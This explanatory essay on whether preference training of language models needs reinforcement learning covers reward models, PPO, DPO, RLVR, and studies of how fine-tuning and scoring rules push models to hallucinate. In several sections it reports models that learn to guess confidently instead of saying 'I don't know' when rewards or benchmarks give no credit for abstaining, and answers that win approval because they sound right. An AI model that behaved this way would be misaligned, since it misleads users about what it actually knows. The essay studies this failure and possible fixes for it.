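# Whether RLHF needs reinforcement learning, and what pairwise human preferences can teach

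## How preference training works, and what "needing reinforcement learning" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and for the first ChatGPT later that year, and developers have trained most leading chat models since then with some version of it. Since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether the reinforcement learning is necessary, or whether supervised learning on the same choices would do as well. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it arises because people use "reinforcement learning" to mean different things.

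### From predicting text to comparing answers

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Pretraining adjusts the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

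$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that turns a situation into a probability distribution over actions. Here the policy is the language model and the situation is a prompt.

A pretrained model is fluent but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example: prompted with "What is the capital of France?", such a model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this by training the model on demonstrations, which are example answers written by people. SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but applies it only to the tokens of the answer.

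Suppose a contractor answers the prompt "Why do leaves turn red in autumn?" with a two-sentence explanation. SFT raises the probability of each token in that explanation, given the question and the tokens before it. A different explanation that is just as correct gets no credit from this example. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the objective also doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as an unexpected synonym.

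After SFT the model can write several answers to the question. Suppose it writes these two:

- Answer A: green chlorophyll breaks down in autumn, and many trees then make a red pigment.
- Answer B: the cold turns the leaves red.

A person reads two answers, A and B, and picks A. The resulting label, a pairwise preference, records that A was judged better than B, but not why or by how much. To gather such labels quickly, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time for the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and one of nine contains thirty-six. The researchers had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so any model trained on these labels has to tolerate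 a lot of noise.

### Turning choices into a score

The standard way to handle that noise is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of preferring one answer is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of an answer is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

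The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal rewards, the formula predicts an even split. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 11 and 10 give the same prediction as rewards of 1 and 0.

A reward model supplies these numbers. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, one that outputs a single score for a prompt and answer where the old layer gave token probabilities. Engineers train it by minimising the following loss, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

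$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0, it predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.73. If the person does choose A, the loss is $-\log 0.73\approx 0.31$, and the update widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person chooses B, the loss is about 1.31, and the update narrows the gap by a larger amount. Over many such judgements, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of people who choose A, so the gap settles at 1 if 73 people in 100 prefer A.

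This part of RLHF is ordinary supervised learning. The resulting score is useful but rough. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels were in the training data. These rates are close to how often the contractors agreed with each other.

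### Raising the score without drifting too far

The last stage trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward alone would be a dangerous target, since the reward model has seen only a small range of answers and its scores become unreliable outside that range. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

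Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the SFT model as it stood before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they come apart. The number $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. For a single sampled answer the penalised score works out as

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

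Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep it near the answers the reward model was trained on.

The leaf example shows the trade-off if we assume that A and B are the only possible answers, that the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and that $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL penalty (with β = 0.5) | Objective |
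|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The best policy writes A about 88% of the time. Always writing A would earn more reward, but the added penalty for moving further from the reference policy would outweigh the gain. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 weakens that penalty, and the best policy then writes A more than 99.9% of the time.

A real policy can write far too many answers for anyone to fill in such a table, and the average in the objective runs over the policy's own answers, which change as the policy changes. Policy-gradient algorithms deal with this by sampling. They rest on an identity which says that the direction of improvement is itself an average over sampled answers:

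$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

In words: sample an answer, score it, and change the parameters so as to make that answer more likely in proportion to its score.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team used, adds two refinements. The first is a value model, another network that predicts the policy's score. PPO uses the difference between the actual and predicted scores, called the advantage. In the example, the policy starts at 50% for each answer and the value model predicts 0.5, so a sampled A has an advantage of +0.5 and becomes more likely, while a sampled B has an advantage of −0.5 and becomes less likely. The second refinement is a limit on how far one batch of samples can move the policy. PPO divides the current probability of each sampled action by its probability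 when the policy sampled it, and once that ratio has moved too far in the intended direction (past 1.2, say), the sample stops contributing to the update. So A might rise from 50% to roughly 60% before the policy has to write new answers. In practice, PPO applies the limit token by token.

As the rounds repeat, the probability of A rises to 88%. By then, the KL term has lowered A's penalised score from 1 to about 0.72 and raised B's from 0 to about 0.71. Neither answer's score is now much above the expected score, so the policy stops changing.

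Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. Their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. Two years earlier, on summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the output of Stiennon's 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Length accounts for some of the advantage in that study, about a third of it at 6.7 billion parameters. These results strongly favor the whole pipeline over imitation alone, but they don't isolate a cause. Unlike the supervised baselines, the winning models had tens of thousands of human comparisons, a different algorithm and a supply of fresh samples.

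### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a fixed dataset of answers collected beforehand. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) reserves the term "offline RLHF" for algorithms that train only on a fixed preference dataset. In online training, the current policy generates new answers, and a person, a reward model or another judge scores or compares them.

The pipeline above causes confusion because it mixes offline and online data. Stiennon and colleagues call their work offline because they sent comparisons to people in large batches and retrained between batches. But within each round, PPO sampled answers from the current policy, so the answers were online even though the human labels were offline. Most of the later dispute is about the answers. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "on-policy" for training on the learner's own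 fresh answers and "off-policy" for training on answers from anywhere else. They use "online" and "offline" to describe whether new interaction continues during training. In preference training the two distinctions mostly coincide, because a dataset collected earlier comes from another model or from an older version of the one being trained.

### Three questions under one name

"Does RLHF need reinforcement learning?" can be a question about the training signal, asking whether a model can just imitate good answers or whether something has to judge the answers it writes itself. Goldberg (2023) reads it this way in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He had wondered why demonstrations wouldn't be enough, but came to think they aren't, chiefly because training a model to imitate answers to factual questions can teach it to make things up.

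The question can also be about the algorithm. Even if the model must learn from comparisons, it may not need policy gradients and value models to do so. Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in May 2023, is a supervised loss that trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model. Later that year, in the Interconnects newsletter post *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, Lambert asked whether alignment needs "the inner workings of reinforcement learning, with value functions, policy gradients, and all". He deliberately left aside whether the data should be online or offline.

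The remaining question is whether training needs fresh answers from the current model or can use a fixed set. This is separate from the choice of algorithm, as a list of actual methods shows.

| Method | Learns from judgements of answers | Uses a policy-gradient algorithm | Uses fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | no | no | no |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | yes | no | no |
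| DPO on newly sampled and compared pairs | yes | no | yes |
| Rejection sampling: sample several answers, keep the best-scored, run SFT on those | yes | no | yes |
| PPO against a reward model | yes | yes | yes |

The early papers compared the top row with the bottom row, which changes all three columns at once. Much of the later literature compares PPO with DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs, which still changes two. If PPO does better in that comparison, the reason might be the policy gradient or the fresh samples, and only the middle rows can help to tell which. If DPO matches PPO when trained on fresh pairs but falls behind when trained on old ones, it would be reasonable to conclude that fresh samples matter and the reinforcement learning algorithm does not.

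Researchers also define reinforcement learning differently. Goldberg counts any method that uses an external scoring function, even one that only picks the best of several answers. By that definition, a person's choice between A and B counts as external scoring, and DPO on a model's own answers is reinforcement learning. He adds that many researchers use the term more narrowly, for a family of techniques with a particular way of working out which actions earned the reward. DPO does not meet the narrower definition, and Lambert's book describes it as "Not an RL algorithm". Two people can therefore agree on every experimental result and still give opposite answers to the question in the newsletter post's title.

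In the month DPO appeared, a reader commented under Goldberg's essay to ask whether a supervised loss on preferences would be enough, since the benefit might come from training on preferences rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The objection holds against Goldberg's argument, which is only against pure imitation and gives no reason to prefer PPO over any other method that learns from a judge.

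### Is RLHF reinforcement learning at all?

Some researchers doubt that even PPO-based RLHF is really reinforcement learning. In a textbook reinforcement learning problem, an agent acts many times in a row, and each action changes the situation it faces next. For example, if a thermostat switches on the heating now, the room will be warmer when it next has to act. In RLHF, the policy receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets one score, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of the answer. A problem like this, with one action and one reward for each context, is called a contextual bandit.

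Calling RLHF a bandit problem is not necessarily a criticism, since Ouyang and colleagues call their own set-up "a bandit environment". *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) classifies RLHF the same way because the reward arrives only when the sequence is complete and later rewards are not discounted relative to earlier ones. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), researchers who trained translation systems on user feedback before large language models had already framed the task as a bandit problem, with a whole translated sentence as the action, and their algorithms did not differ much from those of RLHF.

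One can still treat every token as an action and the text so far as the situation, as PPO does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents the token view and the whole-answer view as two formulations of the same problem. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the token view has no benefit here, because adding a token to a text has a completely predictable effect and the reward model scores only the finished answer, which leaves little for a value model to learn about the stages in between. The paper therefore uses REINFORCE, a much older and simpler policy-gradient algorithm, and treats the whole answer as a single action. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for the token view, because language models write token by token and a reward for each token would carry information that a single score for the answer lacks. Both arguments can be right, since the bandit description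 is accurate as long as the only reward is a score for the complete answer and stops being accurate once someone supplies finer-grained rewards.

*RLHF without RL*, a 2024 essay from the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, goes further. It grants that RLHF is "at best" a contextual bandit, then argues that RLHF differs from ordinary online problems, in which an agent learns something new from the world each time it acts. In RLHF, a reward model that has already finished training scores the policy's answers, so all the outside information entered earlier, with the human preferences. The essay concludes that RLHF is not really online reinforcement learning and more closely resembles supervised learning.

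The point about information is correct for a frozen reward model, but not when people keep labelling answers from the latest policy. The InstructGPT procedure allowed for such labelling, although most of its comparisons came from the earlier supervised models. The bandit argument is a reason to doubt the need for value models, discounting, and other tools for handling delayed consequences. It does not show that a fixed dataset is enough, because an agent facing a bandit problem still has to try actions to find out which ones give high rewards.

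### Tasks with answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning has also become a large part of language model training through a different method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a math problem is right or whether code passes its tests. Lambert dates the term to the release of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, in autumn 2024. DeepSeek R1 made the approach famous soon afterwards. Developers often combine preference training with RLVR. Tülu 3, for example, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then with RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts.

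RLVR can use the same algorithms as RLHF, but its reward depends on whether an answer is correct, not on whether people prefer it. Each check of a proof or program gives the training process information that no earlier preference dataset contained, so the information-flow objection is much weaker here. The usual worry about drifting away from the answers a reward model was trained on is also much weaker, and many RLVR systems drop the KL penalty altogether. The success of reinforcement learning in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about whether a chat model needs it to learn which explanation of autumn leaves people like.

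The dispute over what counts as reinforcement learning also extends to GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek R1, which scores a group of answers to the same prompt relative to one another. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO reduces to a repeated cycle of sampling answers, filtering them by outcome and fine-tuning on the result, if the situation is just the text so far and every token in an answer receives an equal share of the final reward. The samples in that cycle still come from the current model, so the paper's criticism applies to the algorithm, not to the need for fresh data. This may change for agents that run code, browse the web and respond to the results, because their actions affect what they face next. Lambert expects that discounting, which RLHF could safely ignore, may become relevant again for these agents.

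## Why imitating correct answers can teach a model to guess

On April 19, 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, gave a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, on why language models make things up. His explanation also gave a reason not to train on demonstrations alone. The lecture is available from Berkeley News as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*, and the technology news site The Decoder has summarised it.

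Schulman pictured a pretrained network as holding something like a graph of facts. Fine-tuning then teaches the network a function that reads from this graph and writes an answer. If the fine-tuning data contains the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi", and the fact is already in the graph, the network learns to look up what it has and report it, rather than a new fact.

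Now suppose the data also contains the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" The contractor who writes the demonstration knows the film and answers "Solo", but can't see whether the fact is in the model's graph. SFT raises the probability of "Solo" either way. If the fact is in the graph, the update strengthens the route from the question to the fact. If it isn't, the update strengthens whatever makes the model produce a plausible film title without such a route. When the model is later asked about another film that isn't in its graph, it is then more likely to produce a title instead of "I don't know". Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination.

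According to The Decoder, Schulman said that training on incorrect answers can cause the opposite mistake, in which a network withholds information it has. Demonstrators can't see what information a network has, and he expected this problem and its effects to carry over to models trained on other models' outputs, because a small model that copies a large one learns to answer questions whose answers only the large one has learned.

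Goldberg set out the same argument at more length that month and limited it to requests for facts from the model's memory. It doesn't cover requests that supply a text to work from, such as a passage to summarise, or requests for invention, such as a story. When the model lacks the fact, Goldberg argued, it may memorise the demonstrated question and answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may generalise, which is the purpose of training, and learn to answer even when it lacks the fact. In his words, supervised training "teaches the model to lie". He argued that reinforcement learning avoids this because a model that makes up answers will sometimes be right but will score badly over many questions.

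Both men thought demonstrations still had a use. Schulman wanted fine-tuning data to include answers that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error. Imitation would teach the model to produce such answers, and reinforcement learning would teach it when to use them. This can only work if the model has some internal estimate of whether it can answer correctly, and he thought language models could make that estimate at least for simple questions. Goldberg added that demonstrations are a practical place to start, because a reinforcement learning algorithm can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it.

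### What a penalty for wrong answers does

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-c$ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-c)=p-c(1-p)$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when this is positive, which means

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The table applies the rule to a model with a 60% chance of being right.

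| Penalty c | Answer only above | Expected score at 60% | Better choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | abstain |

SFT on answers alone has no equivalent of this threshold. Suppose a model has no information about certain people's birthdays, and the demonstrator, who has looked them up, always supplies a date. Over many such questions, the loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of about 1/365 to each day of the year and zero to "I don't know". Dates sampled from that distribution are wrong 364 times out of 365. Under the scoring rule with $c=3$, the model would lose an average of nearly 3 points per question, even though its SFT loss is as low as possible. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives a related example about the cellist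 Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace. A model that almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is almost always right, but it gets a very high loss if the training text words the answer differently.

The penalty for wrong answers matters more here than the training algorithm. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same rule in reverse. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above $t$, they set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They point out that most tests of language models set the penalty to zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. With no penalty, a guess with any chance of success scores better on average than abstaining, so a developer who selects models by these tests encourages guessing whether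 the training was supervised or not. They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions of existing benchmarks.

Kalai and colleagues also trace hallucination to an earlier stage than Schulman did. They prove that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate when used to classify statements as valid or false. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they can estimate the minimum error rate from the share that appear only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models therefore guess before anyone fine-tunes them, so Schulman's argument can only be about whether imitation makes the guessing worse or harder to remove.

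### Other arguments against pure imitation

Goldberg considered two further arguments and gave them less weight. The first is that a question has many valid answers, but SFT credits only the demonstrator's wording. He found this intuitive but unconvincing, because supervised training works well in practice.

The other concerns negative feedback. Demonstrations show only what to do, so a careless demonstrator can leave the learner with a wrong rule by omitting the examples that would have corrected it. If every demonstration contains a numbered list, for instance, the model has no evidence that a one-line question doesn't need one. A learner that can try its own answer and be told it is bad avoids this problem, provided the teacher is truthful. Goldberg believed this was part of the reason for using reinforcement learning. But a rejected answer in a preference pair is also negative feedback,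 and a supervised loss can use it.

A separate argument, from research on imitation learning, is exposure bias. During SFT, the model predicts each token after a prefix that a person wrote. In use, it continues a prefix that it wrote itself. An early mistake puts it in a situation that the demonstrations never covered, where another mistake is more likely. In theory, a learner with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the expert's examples can make on the order of $T^2\varepsilon$ errors over $T$ steps in the worst case. If an expert also labels the situations the learner reaches, the worst case falls to the order of $T\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is a drop from roughly 10 errors to 0.1.

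It is unclear how much exposure bias matters for language models, since they often recover from a mistake, whereas a self-driving car would leave the road. It probably contributes to some hallucinations. Schulman's list of causes includes a model continuing a mistake it made earlier in the same answer. The remedy is to train the model to continue from its own prefixes, but an expert's corrections to those prefixes can be ordinary supervised labels. Exposure bias is therefore more an argument for fresh samples from the model than for any particular algorithm.

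### The objection from InstructGPT

A reader of Goldberg's essay commented that OpenAI's results contradicted it. A chart in the InstructGPT paper shows the SFT models hallucinating less than both the original GPT-3 models and the models further trained with PPO. If imitation teaches models to make things up and reinforcement learning corrects this, the SFT models should hallucinate the most.

Another reader replied that the chart combines three model sizes. With the sizes separated, this reader wrote, the SFT model hallucinated less than the PPO model only at 175 billion parameters, and that difference was smaller than the PPO model's leads in attempting the correct instruction and following explicit constraints.

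The exchange doesn't settle much, because the figures come from a different kind of task. Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination only on tasks where the answer should contain nothing that is absent from the prompt, such as summarising a text or answering questions about a passage. Their widely quoted improvement, from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT, comes from the same tasks. Goldberg had set these text-based requests aside, and he thought supervised training handled them very well. The chart is evidence against the looser claim that SFT makes models hallucinate in general, but it doesn't cover questions like the one about the Han Solo film, where the model has to rely on memory.

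Commenters also raised a more basic doubt about Schulman's picture, in which the graph of facts stays fixed while fine-tuning adjusts how the model reads from it. Engineers often update all of a model's weights during fine-tuning. Training on "Solo" could then add the fact, as pretraining would have done, and the model would be right to answer "Solo" the next time.

### Experiments with facts the model lacks

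Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time. They took short factual questions based on Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its most likely answer and sixteen random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for about 36% of the questions.

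They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested each trained model on questions that were not in its fine-tuning set, so it had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown examples had done almost no harm. They did more harm with longer training. When half the training facts were unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after fifty passes. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on the questions the pretrained model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

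A linear regression summarised the pattern, where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model had learned, as shares of the training set:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Learning known examples helped about as much as learning unknown ones hurt. The effects had the same signs, but smaller coefficients, on seven types of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for Schulman's account, because training on unknown locations made the model worse at questions about founders, as if it had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

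Later work found a different explanation for most of the damage. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on newer open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they left out the unknown facts.

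They then asked whether the model was learning a habit or losing facts it once had. They invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made by recombining pieces of real city names, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were simply learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should do equal harm, since it knew nothing about either. They did not. After a million invented facts, the realistic names had cost the model up to 39 points of accuracy on real places, and the identifiers between 0 and 4. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell further the more the invented names resembled real ones:

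| Invented names | Loss of accuracy on real places (points) |
|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 2.1 |
| Realistic names with two pieces replaced | 3.8 |
| Realistic names with one piece replaced | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 10.3 |

So most of the loss looks like interference between similar memories. The model's internal representations of "Bergadena" and Milan overlap, so teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece.

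Supervised training can also prevent most of this. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts only, froze a copy, and added a KL penalty that kept later predictions close to the copy's. This cut the loss of accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, another option is to update only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model then learned the question format and about 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy stayed at 93%.

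This changes how to read the 2024 result but leaves part of Schulman's claim untested. Kaplan and colleagues count a hallucination only when the model gets wrong a question it used to get right. Schulman was mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer, and with whether it says that it can't. To test that, an experiment has to give the model a real option to abstain, then check whether SFT removes that option.

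### Probing the model before writing the labels

If the problem is that demonstrators can't see what the model knows, one remedy is to test its knowledge before choosing the training answers. Gekhman and colleagues tried this, using "I don't know" as the training answer to every question the model didn't know. The trained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it got about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong. The model trained with ordinary labels got 43% right and 57% wrong. Longer training also no longer reduced the accuracy of the model taught to say "I don't know".

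Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had already turned this idea into a method in *R-Tuning*. They asked the model every training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. Each training example kept its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Ordinary SFT on this data taught the model to add a statement of confidence to its answers. A variant sorted the questions without using correct answers. It sampled ten answers to each question and marked as unsure the half of the questions whose answers varied most.

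They scored the results by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. For a 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the score rose from 51.9 with ordinary SFT to 68.9. The gains on smaller models were mostly slight, and on one test of a 7-billion-parameter model ordinary SFT scored higher, 78.1 to 74.6.

Preferences offer another route. Tian and colleagues sampled several short biographies of the same person from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and several answers to each of a set of medical questions. They used software to split every text into claims and check each claim against Wikipedia. In each pair, they marked the text with the larger share of supported claims as the preferred answer, then trained on the pairs with DPO. In a second version, which needed no reference text, they turned each claim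 into a question, asked the model that question twenty times, and used the share of the most common answer as a measure of the model's confidence in the claim.

For Llama 2, the average biography contained these numbers of claims:

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 2's own general-purpose RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 |
| DPO, pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 |
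| DPO, pairs scored by model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 |

The comparison with the RLHF model is a little unfair, since that model had to be good at many tasks and the DPO models trained specifically on biographies. The comparison with SFT is more informative. Human checkers confirmed the improvement over SFT for the earlier Llama model, rating 85% of the facts in its biographies correct after DPO with Wikipedia scores, up from 58% after SFT. The confidence-based version was less reliable, and on medical questions it slightly increased the earlier model's errors. Still, training on a fixed set of pairs with a supervised loss cut factual errors by more than half, with no policy gradient. Unlike demonstrations, the pairs included a judgement of how accurate the model's own text was.

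### Rewards for abstaining

The experiment in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing Schulman's proposal. It used GRPO to train models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule above with $c=1$. GRPO makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the group of answers sampled with it. With these rewards, the average is negative exactly when wrong answers in the group outnumber right ones, so abstaining, with its reward of 0, becomes more likely on questions the model gets wrong more often than right, which is the 50% threshold.

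For comparison, they also trained with a reward that gave −1 to abstentions as well as wrong answers, with plain SFT, and with a version of R-Tuning that replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B answering CRAG questions from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45% | 15% | −4 |
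| SFT on correct answers | 29% | 71% | 0% | −42 |
| R-Tuning | 26% | 40% | 35% | −14 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scores −1 | 43% | 57% | 0% | −14 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scores 0 | 39% | 16% | 45% | +22 |

The second row matches Schulman's prediction. Before training, the model declined to answer about one question in seven. After SFT on correct answers, it never declined, and its errors rose from 45% to 71%. A Qwen model went from abstaining on about 21% of the questions to none. But answering questions it used to decline can't account for all the extra errors, because the share of right answers fell too. On grade-school math problems, the SFT model's accuracy dropped from 83% to 16%, which suggests that training on bare answers also damaged its ability to reason before answering.

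Reinforcement learning with the wrong reward also eliminated abstention. It produced more right answers than SFT, but the model guessed on every question it couldn't answer. The two reinforcement learning rows use the same algorithm and questions, and differ only in whether an honest "I don't know" is scored as low as an error. Scoring them the same raised the share of wrong answers by 41 points.

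Changing the reward for abstaining moved behaviour in the direction the threshold formula predicts. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining raises the break-even confidence from 50% to 75%, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 25%. In runs where the model also received retrieved documents, it abstained on 15% of questions with the penalty, 24% with the neutral reward and 34% with the positive reward, while its errors fell from 27% to 19% to 16%. The scorer also has to be accurate. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the answers with a rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right. If a checker rejects most correct answers, abstaining earns more reward on average than answering, even when the model knows the answer.

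R-Tuning does badly in this comparison, but the test was not quite fair to it. Wei and colleagues relabelled a training question only if all 256 of the model's sampled answers were wrong, so the model was still trained to answer a question it got right once in 256 tries. The reward, by contrast, favoured abstaining whenever the model's chance of being right was below 50%. A supervised baseline with labels set at the same threshold would have been a closer match. When the Qwen model answered from memory, R-Tuning was slightly ahead on two of the four benchmarks by the right-minus-wrong measure, mostly because it declined to answer so often. But R-Tuning also led to abstaining where it made no sense. On the grade-school math problems, the Llama model trained with R-Tuning abstained 91% of the time, compared with 3% for the one trained with the neutral reward.

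### Whether this is a need for reinforcement learning

Goldberg argues that factual questions require reinforcement learning because nobody knows what the model knows. That was a fair description of how contractors wrote demonstrations in 2023, but an engineer can find out what the model knows by asking it questions and checking its answers. Supervised labels can then apply any threshold. For $c=3$, one could sample a hundred answers to each question, train on the correct answer if more than 75 of them are right, and train on "I don't know" otherwise. The argument therefore rules out only labels that ignore the model's knowledge.

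Reinforcement learning does have an advantage in timing. A probe describes the model before training, but training changes what the model can answer. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding a probe to their own method and rewarding "I don't know" on questions the model had failed beforehand. On CRAG with retrieved documents, the right-minus-wrong score fell from 37 to 33, which they attributed to the probe being out of date. DPO also did better with newer samples in the same setting. It scored 7 with a fixed set of pairs. Generating and judging new pairs between rounds raised the score to 28 by the third round, though a fourth lowered it to 19. GRPO, which samples continuously, reached 37. These results favour fresh samples, but the remaining gap between DPO and GRPO could come from the algorithm, how often it samples, or how well the researchers tuned each method.

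Someone who repeats the probe after every round of SFT is sampling answers, scoring them and updating the model on the result. This is reinforcement learning under Goldberg's broad definition, so his conclusion holds almost automatically, but it fails under the narrow definition, which classifies the procedure as supervised learning.

Under either definition, Goldberg doesn't show that ordinary RLHF supplies the right scores. A reward model trained on people's choices penalises an invented fact only if those people noticed it was invented. Schulman acknowledged in his lecture that labelers often lack the information to verify a claim, and that their approval depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right". In Wei and colleagues' tests without retrieved documents, an RLHF baseline answered more questions wrongly than the untrained model did, averaging 58% against 53% for Llama and 63% against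 61% for Qwen across the four benchmarks.

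## How a supervised loss can replace the reinforcement learning step

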